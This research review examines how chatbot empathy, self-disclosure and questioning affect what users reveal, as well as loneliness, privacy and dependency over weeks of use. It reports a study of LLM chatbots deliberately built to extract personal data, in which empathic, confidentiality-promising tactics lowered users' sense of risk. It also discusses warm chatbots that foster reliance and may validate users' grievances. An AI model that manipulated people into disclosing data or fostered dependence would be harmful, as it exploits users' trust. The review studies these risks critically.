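People can feel safe with a chatbot without disclosing more to it, as happened with the forgetful "stranger". What people say they would disclose can also differ from what they actually reveal, so it matters which one a study measured.

A chatbot can encourage disclosure by replying with empathy, talking about its own feelings, or asking personal questions. Only empathy is a form of affirmation, so comparing it with the other two gives some idea of how much affirmation adds to disclosure.

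### Empathic wording

In *The Impact of Empathetic Language on Willingness to Disclose*, Sadoukri (2025) tested empathic wording with 114 people, mostly young adults. A scripted chatbot presented eight questions about matters such as loneliness, exercise and drug use, and participants rated how willing they would be to answer, without answering. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the chatbot introduced each question with a supportive sentence and then reacted warmly. Before asking about loneliness, for instance, it described the feeling as one that nearly everyone has. The other half got only the questions and acknowledgements such as "Your answer has been recorded".

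People rated the warm chatbot's empathy at 3.68 out of 5 and the neutral one's at 2.68 (d = 1.44). But their average willingness to disclose was almost identical, at 3.19 with the warm chatbot and 3.17 with the neutral one. Before the conversation, people had said how willing they were to share mental health information with a chatbot, and those answers predicted willingness to disclose better than the chatbot's warmth did.

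This student experiment had fewer participants than the 200 Sadoukri had planned. We calculate from the reported figures that the results are compatible with anything from a decrease of about a third of a standard deviation to an increase of about 0.4, so empathy could still have a modest effect.

The warm chatbot also told people they were free not to share. If someone was unwilling to answer, it replied that this was completely okay, so it affirmed not sharing as warmly as sharing. In the intimacy process model, a good response to one disclosure encourages the next, but people in this experiment disclosed nothing for the chatbot to respond to. The experiment is a fair test of putting kind words around a question, but it provides little evidence about the effect of responding well to a disclosure.

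In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) measured what people revealed in real conversations. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that either behaved normally or tried to collect personal details. The "direct" chatbot openly asked for details throughout the conversation. The "user-benefits" chatbot helped with the user's request before asking. The empathic chatbot did the same, but also validated people's feelings, told short stories about others' experiences and promised confidentiality. Software then counted the details people gave, such as age, job, hobbies or health conditions.

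| Chatbot | Personal details collected | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | 3 |
| Direct | Most, together with user-benefits | 16 |
| User-benefits | Most, together with direct | 17 |
| Empathic | More than ordinary, fewer than direct and user-benefits | 4 |

The cases of false details come from a random sample of 70 people who admitted giving them. Zhan and colleagues could confirm 40 of these cases, mostly by comparing the conversations with recruitment records.

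The empathic chatbot collected fewer details than the user-benefits chatbot, which followed the same steps without the emotional support and asked for details about as often. The empathic chatbot collected more than the ordinary one, but this is a weaker comparison because the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for details, so the difference doesn't show that empathy increases disclosure.

This may be because the empathic chatbot's questions stayed closer to what the user wanted to talk about. A man who explains at length why he dreads going to work reveals a lot about himself, but software that counts details may record only his job. The count is therefore a better measure of how many facts people disclosed than of how intimate their messages were.

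Zhan and colleagues still consider empathy the best strategy for extracting data, because people saw the empathic chatbot as less risky and reported giving it less false information. One person who talked with the direct chatbot felt interrogated. Empathy seems to have made people more comfortable and truthful, but it did not lead them to give more details.

People who use chatbots for support describe a stronger effect. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans in 2025 for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, and almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One woman had talked a lot about her grief for her father with a chatbot that remembered what she had told it and said her feelings made sense.

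Most interviewees did not think a chatbot could care about them or share their emotions, but they still felt that it understood their situation and accepted their feelings. The interviews suggest that people may open up to a chatbot even if they don't feel cared for. One man found it easier to share personal things because the chatbot had no genuine empathy, which spared him embarrassment. But the woman who had lost her father said she would be less open about trauma if a chatbot seemed too robotic.

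Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had already found a chatbot empathetic, and relied on what those people remembered. Someone in mourning may confide a lot in any patient listener and later credit the listener's kindness. *When AI chatbots understand emotions* (Peng, Qian and He, 2026), a survey of 352 people, also found that those who felt safe with a chatbot and understood by it reported disclosing more. Feeling understood could lead people to disclose more, but people who disclose more also give a chatbot more to respond to, which could make them feel understood.

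### A chatbot that talks about itself

When someone confides in us, we often feel we should offer something in return. People respond this way to some extent even to a machine that claims no feelings. *Disclosure decisions*, a 2026 paper on what makes people reveal information, describes an early experiment in which a computer gave a fact about itself before each question. For example, it said that most users never needed the high speeds it could run at, so it rarely reached its full potential, and then asked about the person's biggest disappointment in life. People disclosed more than when the computer only asked the questions.

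*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) reports a longer experiment, also known as "I Hear You, I Feel You". For three weeks, 47 students in Japan talked with a chatbot for about seven to ten minutes a day. The chatbot asked all of them about their mood and their day, and every second day it also asked two sensitive questions, such as whether they had ever experienced abuse.

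The students were in three groups. The chatbot asked one group only the sensitive questions. It also made small talk with the other two, saying little about its own feelings to one and a lot to the other. The students knew that the chatbot's stories came from a human counsellor's life. When students answered the sensitive questions, the chatbot gave all three groups the same brief acknowledgements.

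Lee measured disclosure by counting words and having two people grade how much information, thought and feeling each answer contained. On the sensitive questions, students wrote most when the chatbot had been very open about itself and least when there had been no small talk. Both small-talk groups also expressed more feeling than the group without small talk, and the gap widened after about day 11. The small-talk groups wrote more in the daily entries about mood and events too, but there the groups did not differ in depth.

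Students in the group without small talk had neither friendly conversation nor personal disclosures from the chatbot. One compared the experience to filling in a survey every day, and another found the chatbot a little impolite. Comparing the two small-talk groups shows the effect of the chatbot's openness more clearly, because both discussed the same topics. Students whose chatbot made deeper disclosures wrote longer answers to the sensitive questions, but those answers did not clearly express more feeling. Each group had only about 16 students, and the statistical analysis seems to have treated repeated answers from the same student as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

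The experiment suggests that people can open up without much affirmation, since the chatbot responded to painful answers with little more than "I understand". One student who had received its deeper disclosures felt responsible for answering seriously because it had shared its own experiences, which is closer to obligation than to feeling accepted. Liang and colleagues also found signs that people matched their chatbot's level of openness.

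But a chatbot can reveal too much about itself. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 students talk briefly with a scripted AI counsellor. When the counsellor looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it disclosed a little about itself, and less close if it expressed deep emotions. When it looked human, closeness generally rose with the depth of its disclosures. The study measured closeness and trust, not what students disclosed, which may not change in the same way. In a counselling experiment summarised in *From robots to chatbots*, people disclosed less when the chatbot's human-like features included a visual one. Many chatbots have no face, so it is unclear how much emotion they can express before it puts people off.

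### Questions that invite depth

Much of what people reveal depends on what the chatbot asks. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the ordinary chatbot collected almost no personal information because it seldom asked for any. They also ran each type of chatbot on three language models. The model that asked for details least often collected the fewest, and the one that collected the most tended to ask several questions at once.

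The setting also affects how much people disclose. When Zhan and colleagues used a form to ask for personal details in exchange for a more personalised chat, only 24% of people gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to chatbots that tried to collect them. People may find it more awkward to ignore a question in conversation than to leave a box blank on a form.

These are mostly simple facts, and more intimate answers usually require more personal questions. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on humans, which suggests that people become close when they answer a series of increasingly personal questions, and that small talk does not have the same effect. Telari and colleagues' deep questions likewise led people to disclose more to a chatbot.

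*Alter egos alter engagement* (You, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gives some idea of how much disclosure can change while affirmation stays the same. An animated chatbot asked 96 students at the University of Florida the same nine open questions about mental well-being and replied to each answer with empathy. Half the students, chosen at random, answered as themselves. The others first described a friend or relative who might benefit from the conversation, and then answered as that person.

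Students who took another person's perspective wrote more and expressed deeper thoughts. The chatbot had the same instructions for showing empathy whichever perspective students took, so the difference probably comes from the perspective. Distance from a painful subject may make it easier to discuss. For example, a student may find it easier to describe a roommate who can't cope with exams than to write "I can't cope with my exams."

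These answers are not straightforward self-disclosure, because some students may have projected their own troubles onto a friend, while others may have revealed a friend's troubles without permission. The two measures of openness also gave opposite results. Students who answered as themselves wrote less, but their willingness to use well-being chatbots increased more. If You and colleagues had relied on stated willingness, they might have concluded that taking another perspective made people less open.

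In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a relationship-seeking style raised disclosure by 2.47 points and emotional topics raised it by 6.66. Affirmation accounts for at most part of the 2.47-point increase, because the relationship-seeking chatbots also expressed emotions and talked about themselves. These results, Sadoukri's null result and the fewer details collected by the empathic chatbot suggest that affirmation increases disclosure less than the topic and the questions do.

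That conclusion is least certain for intimate conversations that continue over many messages. Suppose a chatbot's question leads a woman to say that she sometimes regrets having children. The chatbot's reply may affect whether she explains why or changes the subject. An experiment could test this by asking everyone the same deep questions, responding to each answer with either affirmation or a neutral acknowledgement, and grading how much people disclose next. It would also need to test sympathy ("that sounds exhausting") separately from affirmation ("you have every right to feel that way"), since sympathy alone might be enough to keep people talking.

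What people disclose can also change how affirming a chatbot is. Kwok and colleagues simulated users talking with four language models and compared the replies to equally personal messages after different conversation histories. Earlier disclosures particularly affected whether a model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The effect depended on how much deep disclosure had built up. Most of the differences were smaller but still detectable after the user sent four messages on shallow subjects. Someone who has just described a divorce might therefore get a different amount of pushback on a work dispute than someone who starts with the dispute.

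### What disclosing does for the person

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether people benefit from telling a chatbot about their feelings. Ho describes the experiment in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either their feelings about something that worried them or their schedule for the day. They told some people their partner was a human and others that it was a chatbot. Every partner was human, because the researchers thought chatbots of the time could not respond well enough to emotional disclosures.

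People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer towards their conversation partner afterwards than those who described their schedule. They disclosed about as much, and benefited about as much, whether they thought they were talking with a chatbot or a human.

*Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper on companion chatbots, reports that the experiment had 98 participants. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference between the effects of a supposed chatbot and a supposed human. Ho (2018) also reports in her dissertation that disclosure behaviour and future well-being did depend on whether people thought their partner was a chatbot or a human. The similarity may therefore apply mainly to how people feel immediately after a conversation.

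Humans wrote the replies, so the results apply to a chatbot that responds as well as a person does. This was a serious limitation in 2018, but it matters less now because people in several more recent experiments rated AI-written support at least as highly as support from strangers.

Ho and her colleagues varied what people talked about but not how affirming the partner was, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from putting a worry into words and how much from the replies. People can evidently benefit from a listener that says very little. One student who had no small talk with Lee's chatbot valued its sensitive questions because thinking back to hard times made them realise how much stronger they had become. But Ho points out that opening up can do harm if the listener responds badly, so an affirming reply may be useful partly because it avoids that harm.

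### The privacy cost

A chatbot that makes it easier to talk about grief can also make it easier to reveal information people would rather keep private. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed did nothing to protect their privacy during empathetic conversations. A few expected more protection from an empathetic chatbot because they assumed its developers would take particular care with personal data. Some others took precautions, such as typing instead of speaking because it was too easy to get carried away when speaking.

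A chatbot's kind replies are poor evidence of what happens to people's data. People trusted the empathic chatbot built by Zhan and colleagues about as much as the ordinary one, and thought its requests for personal details were about as justified, although its purpose was to collect information about them. People can at least tell from a blunt request that someone wants their data, and many gave the direct chatbot a false name or a vague location.

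Knowing that other people will read a conversation does not always make users more careful. Several students in Lee's study felt comfortable answering sensitive questions even though they knew researchers might read their answers. In a later phase, students shared their answers with a mental health professional through the chatbot, and what they disclosed only to the chatbot stayed just as deep. People seem to care more about how someone reacts in the moment than about who might read their words later.

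Privacy controls might help people manage the risk. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each person imagined discussing anxiety, depression or relationship trouble with a new chatbot, then rated four of nine privacy controls. The questions included how much each control would change their willingness to use the chatbot for such a conversation.

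The option to delete conversations or an entire account had the largest positive effect, ahead of processing messages on the user's own device and opting out of having them used to train models. People had trouble understanding how those two options worked, whereas most have deleted a message before. Requiring a second form of identification at login made people feel better protected but less willing to use the chatbot, since it adds an obstacle when someone is already upset.

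All of these figures measure what people said they would be willing to do. Kwesi and colleagues asked people directly how each control would affect them, which draws attention to privacy in a way that a real conversation about a break-up would not. People who say a delete button would reassure them may never look for one. The study also did not vary how affirming the chatbot was, so it can't show whether a delete button encourages disclosure more than an affirming reply does.

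The option to delete conversations could even increase the risk if it reassures people too much. Earlier research cited by Kwesi and colleagues found that giving people more control over their data can lead them to take greater risks in what they disclose. A man who knows he can delete a conversation may describe an affair he would otherwise have kept to himself. Some participants doubted that deletion would remove everything, including what the company had already inferred from their messages. If they are right, he could end up more exposed than he would have been without the option to delete.

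## Whether the comfort lasts: loneliness and well-being over weeks

Researchers measured most of the benefits described so far within minutes of a conversation. Loneliness, the distress of having less social connection than one wants, is a harder test. A person can be lonely in a crowded office or live alone without being lonely. A chatbot might ease that distress for an evening or change how connected a person feels in general, and researchers need different experiments to test these two effects.

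### Relief after fifteen minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for short-term relief. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking with a chatbot called Jessie, talking with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Some who talked with Jessie believed she was human. Before and afterwards, everyone rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 on statements such as "I feel left out".

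| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot believed to be human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with a stranger did. Its advantage over YouTube is less certain, because the two reductions differ by less than 4 points and the groups had only 54 and 37 people.

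De Freitas and colleagues examined why the chatbot helps in another experiment, with 1,381 people. They compared Jessie, which was instructed to be caring and friendly, with two other versions of the same model. One was a formal assistant that gave concise help without emotional language. The other could only do arithmetic, correct grammar and convert units. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the assistant, and did not fall with the limited version.

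Participants also rated how far they felt heard, a measure close to perceived responsiveness, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". Jessie averaged 70.6 out of 100, the assistant 24.9 and the limited version 11.5. In a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for 6.1 of the 6.6 points by which Jessie outperformed the assistant. The chatbot's conversational competence seems to have accounted for only about 1.2 points. The paper reports 2.7 for this comparison and 1.2 for the comparison with the limited version, but the competence ratings fit only if the two figures are swapped.

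Feeling heard is therefore a likely reason for the relief. But participants rated the chatbot after the conversation, so those who already felt better may have given it more credit for listening. Jessie also differed from the assistant in name, formality and friendliness, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of affirmation.

People who rate their loneliness twice within 20 minutes may also guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran a final experiment in which 713 people answered the loneliness questions only after the conversation. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked with Jessie and 36.9 among those who had used the limited chatbot (d = 0.40), so the relief does not depend on asking people twice.

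### A week of daily conversations

To test whether the relief lasts, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk with Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. This version remembered details from earlier conversations. A comparison group only rated their loneliness once a day. The main analysis covers the 314 people in the chatbot group and the 362 in the comparison group who completed all seven days.

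In the group that talked with the chatbot Jessie, loneliness fell after the conversation on every day of the week, with the largest drop on the first day. It averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 afterwards. The comparison group's average was about 5 points higher than the second figure, or about 36, which is almost the same as the chatbot group's average before each conversation. Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, but no faster in the chatbot group.

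So the relief seems to have largely worn off by the next day. Suppose a woman's loneliness is 40 every evening before she opens the app and 34 when she closes it. After a week she has had seven helpful conversations, but she is as lonely as she was at the start. The paper's abstract describes a chatbot that "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", which could easily suggest a cumulative benefit. The published version, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, claims only a reduction in "momentary feelings of loneliness", which describes the data better.

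### Trials lasting two to four weeks

Longer trials have mostly asked people at the end of the study how lonely they feel in general, instead of asking right after a conversation. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, students either chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, texted a randomly chosen first-year student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

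Only the students who texted another student were less lonely on day 15. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although UBC reports that students had less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. Sam's messages also expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages did, so a more empathetic partner did not make students less lonely.

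In a newsletter article about the study, Metko mentions that the paired students met in person at the beginning, which gave the human partners an advantage unrelated to what they wrote. A new acquaintance on the same campus may become someone to have lunch with, and this could reduce loneliness more than the texts. The journal is therefore the better comparison for judging whether Sam helped. However, students were asked for only one meaningful message a day, and 15 minutes of conversation might have helped more.

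In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants submitted daily screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. The chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness or to "social health", a scale that covers friendships, family and belonging. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one De Freitas and colleagues measured after a single conversation (d of 0.2 to 0.3).

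In the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more human-like were much more likely to say it had helped their social interactions and relationships. Yet they did not score higher on the social health scale. Some may have noticed a benefit that the scale misses, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when users report that a companion has improved their social life.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Neither assignment had a significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether that is better or worse than not using one. Kirk and colleagues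 also studied chatbot use over four weeks. They compared chatbots that were more or less relationship-seeking and found no benefit to health.

In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The group assigned to AI conversations rated them as pleasant but ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the other group, and ate more dinners alone.

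This result deserves more weight than those of the smaller trials, but the harm may be slight. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget and colleagues aimed for enough participants to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If the effect on loneliness were that small, a random person from the AI group would be lonelier than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers relied on participants to report how often they had conversations with the AI. They did not see the conversations, so we don't know how affirming the replies were.

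The table compares the main trials by what their comparison groups did.

| Comparison group | Length | Loneliness in the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Rated loneliness once a day | 1 week | Lower just after conversations |
| Wrote a sentence in a journal | 2 weeks | No clear difference |
| Texted another student | 2 weeks | Did not fall, while it fell in the comparison group |
| Played word games | 3 weeks | No clear difference |
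| Carried on as usual | 4 weeks | Higher |

Some longer studies are more favourable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented AI companion had better well-being than students without it. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes another student experiment and warns that participants probably knew which group the researchers expected to improve. Participants in the trials in the table knew which activity they were doing, so they may also have guessed what the researchers expected. Such guesses usually make a treatment look better, which makes the French result more striking.

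### Why heavy users can be lonelier without the chatbot causing it

The conditions Fang and colleagues assigned made no clear difference, but people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier, socialise less and show more signs of dependence. These links were small, and they are only correlations because participants decided whether to continue beyond the required five minutes a day.

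An invented example shows how such a correlation can arise. Suppose 100 people are isolated, with an average loneliness of 60, and 100 are well connected, with an average of 30. Forty of the isolated people use a chatbot heavily, compared with ten of the others. If the chatbot has no effect on anyone, the averages are:

heavy users: (40 × 60 + 10 × 30) / 50 = 54

light users: (60 × 60 + 90 × 30) / 150 = 42

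Heavy users are 12 points lonelier simply because isolated people are more likely to become heavy users. Even if the chatbot reduced every heavy user's loneliness by 5 points, heavy users would still average 49 and look worse off than light users.

A survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk with invented characters, fits this pattern. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that people with fewer close relationships were somewhat more likely to use the platform mainly for companionship. People who used it this way had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot. But across all users, more intensive use went with higher well-being. We would expect the opposite if time with a chatbot were harmful in itself, unless happier people also tended to use it more.

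People who give companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot may already be lonelier than people who enjoy making up stories with a fictional character. The well-being questionnaire also included questions on loneliness, social support and belonging. Part of the link between companionship use and well-being may therefore exist because people who lack company look for it.

Zhang and colleagues also had access to 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 users. About 12% of everyone surveyed gave companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot using words such as "friend" or "partner". A single question about purpose therefore misses much of the companionship that people get from chatbots. Those who name companionship as their main purpose may be an unusually lonely minority. A survey at a single point in time cannot establish whether chatbots cause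 their loneliness, as the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests they could.

Following the same people over time removes some of these problems. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika". They compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after the first post on a Replika forum. They matched these people with similar Reddit users who had not posted there, including users of ChatGPT and of voice assistants, and calculated a difference in differences:

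effect = (after − before, Replika users) − (after − before, comparison users)

This calculation removes differences that stay constant over time. For example, a man who has always written about being lonely counts as evidence against Replika only if he starts writing about it more. On this measure, Replika users' posts contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts after they joined the forum, as well as more expressions of grief and a greater focus on other people.

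However, the method can't remove the effects of other events that happen around the time users join Replika. A woman whose husband dies may download the app that month and also write more about grief and loneliness for the next year. The rise in expressions of grief suggests that some users were in this position. Others may have been grieving for Replika itself after the company removed its erotic content in 2023. A first forum post is also an imprecise starting date, because many people probably used the app before they wrote about it. People who have become more comfortable describing their feelings may also write about loneliness more often without being lonelier.

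Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries up to four times over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that in the same study, major life events such as break-ups and moving house did not predict a later increase in chatbot use.

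That makes the most obvious alternative explanation less likely, though it doesn't rule out slower changes, such as a friendship that gradually fades. The evidence for the second half of the cycle also depends on the measure. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

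### Why short and long studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from when each study measured loneliness, since a chatbot can relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it overall. Short experiments measure how people feel right after a conversation, while a questionnaire at the end of a month covers life in general. In the week-long experiment, people felt relief after each conversation but showed little sign of it the next day. Li and colleagues' students were likewise in a better mood after chatting but no less lonely after two weeks.

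Novelty may explain some of the rest. In the week-long experiment, the first conversation gave the most relief, and later ones each helped by a similar, smaller amount. Guingrich and Graziano describe an older study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks and liked it less as time went on. Mitsuku was far less capable than current models, so repetitive replies may have caused the decline. Fading novelty could explain why benefits disappear, but not why the French participants ended up lonelier than people who had no assigned conversations.

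Timing doesn't explain that difference either, but what the comparison groups were doing may. In the 15-minute experiment, people in the "nothing" group had to sit without a phone, a pet or another person, and they became lonelier. Almost any activity would compare well with that. The French comparison group carried on with their lives, which for many people included phone calls and dinners with friends. If AI conversations replaced even a few of those, the chatbot group could lose more than it gained.

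A short daily conversation takes too little time to keep people from many dinners with others. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may instead prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone. Fréget and colleagues had listed both possibilities before the trial, noting that an AI might take a user's side in a conflict and make reconciliation less likely. For instance, a man who is told every evening that his sister treated him unfairly may be slower to call her. This would link affirmation directly to loneliness, but the trial did not vary how affirming the AI was, so the idea remains untested.

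The task itself might also have caused harm, because the French participants had to think about personal matters every day and some may have dwelt on troubles they would otherwise have ignored. A comparison group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would show how much of the harm came from the AI. Li and colleagues included a diary condition, and their chatbot did no worse, but one sentence a day gives people little chance to ruminate.

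Results may also depend on who takes part. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, told UBC that chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than to students surrounded by potential friends. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that lonelier people benefited in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. In a New York pilot mentioned by Osmonbekov, nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported feeling less lonely.

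These results are encouraging but not conclusive. People who are unusually lonely when a study begins tend to be less lonely later, even without help, because some of them joined at a particularly bad time. A pilot needs a comparison group to rule this out. Guingrich and Graziano also compared more and less vulnerable people and found no difference in how much they thought Replika had affected their social lives, though the more vulnerable group had only 31 members.

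Trials also recruit people who might never have chosen a chatbot for company. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, 22% of the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey had used Replika again, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games. The trial mostly measured the effects of talking with a companion at researchers' request. Someone who looks for one at a difficult time may get more comfort from it, or more harm if it replaces other company. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some of these people to wait a month before starting.

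### Feeling understood and being connected

Even for people who want a companion, feeling understood may not be enough to end loneliness. The scale in Guingrich and Graziano's trial includes the statements "I have nobody to talk to" and "I lack companionship". A good conversation with a chatbot might change someone's answer to the first, at least that evening, but it is less likely to change their answer to the second if they still eat alone and have no one to invite to their birthday.

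The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley made an argument similar to Osmonbekov's, that a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person. The De Freitas experiments show that people can feel heard by a chatbot and that feeling heard goes with less loneliness for a while. Epley's argument is more convincing about lasting loneliness, which depends on whether someone will remember your news next week and want to see you. A chatbot with memory can remember your news, but it can't visit you in person.

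The studies also differ in who the human partner was. De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot helped as much as a person, but that person was an anonymous participant whom nobody expected to meet again. In the two-week trial, the human partner was someone on the same campus. According to UBC, students were more likely to respond in kind to a person's empathy than to Sam's, and those paired with a person were more likely to keep texting after the study than the chatbot group was to keep chatting. A chatbot may be an adequate substitute for a stranger in a single conversation, but people who keep talking to a stranger can become friends with them.

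Another result hints that talking with a companion chatbot may leave people wanting company. In the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". After one week, the chatbot group averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the word-game group 1.46, with a similar gap after two weeks. The groups did not differ at the start or on day 21. Because the study made many comparisons, the gap may be due to chance. If it is real, it could be good or bad for users, depending on whether they respond by calling a friend or by opening the app again.

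## How repeated use can turn into reliance

Someone may return to a chatbot because she enjoys talking to it or because she has begun to miss it. Psychologists who study addiction call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the urge to seek or continue it "wanting". The two usually occur together, but not always. A smoker may get little pleasure from his twentieth cigarette of the day and still go out in the rain to buy another packet.

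Kirk and colleagues designed their four-week trial to test whether liking and wanting also separate when people talk with a relationship-seeking chatbot. They made five versions of one model by setting the strength (λ) of a steering vector to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The lowest setting made the model cold and formal, and the highest made it warm and personal. They randomly assigned about 400 people to each version and asked them to talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, such as health or relationships, and half debated British policy. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 started the trial, and 91% of those reached the final session.

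Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the short or the long study, so comparing the two studies gives weaker evidence than comparing the five versions.

### Less liking, more wanting

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

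Only about half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions. Engagement ratings for those fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings for the cold versions rose by 0.19:

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 7 points

Liking for the warm chatbots fell by only about 3 points over the month. People also grew to appreciate a chatbot that stuck to the task.

To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week whether they felt sad that their conversations with the AI were finished. This "separation distress" was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions. By our calculation, the gap between warm and cold versions widened by nearly 3 points between the first week and the fourth. People who had talked with a warm version also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points compared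 with the cold versions. After a single session, the chatbot's style made no detectable difference to this inclination a month later.

Liking and wanting therefore moved in opposite directions, but the changes were small and their timing makes them harder to interpret. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. In earlier weeks, "finished this week" meant finished only until Monday. A woman who answered 40 three times and then 50 may have become more attached, or she may have been reacting to the coming loss of access. The evidence that distress rose faster with warmer versions is also weak (p = 0.045).

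Attachment often deepens as novelty fades, including in good marriages. Kirk and colleagues think their result differs from this pattern because people also felt less understood as the weeks passed. The warm versions raised perceived understanding by 10.3 points on average, but it fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster with warmer ones. We would expect it to rise in a developing friendship. The decline may be partly due to the model, Llama-3.1-70B, since weaker models are more likely to repeat themselves. A better model might keep people feeling understood for longer.

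### Goodbyes and individual patterns

People can't always report their own attachment accurately, so Kirk and colleagues also observed a choice. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% of participants said goodbye. The odds were about half as high after a single session, which corresponds to roughly 28%.

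People who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). But people were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version, some perhaps out of politeness or curiosity. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

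Kirk and colleagues then classified participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. Both rose for 45% of people. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign of dependency forming. For every 23 people who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, one additional person showed it.

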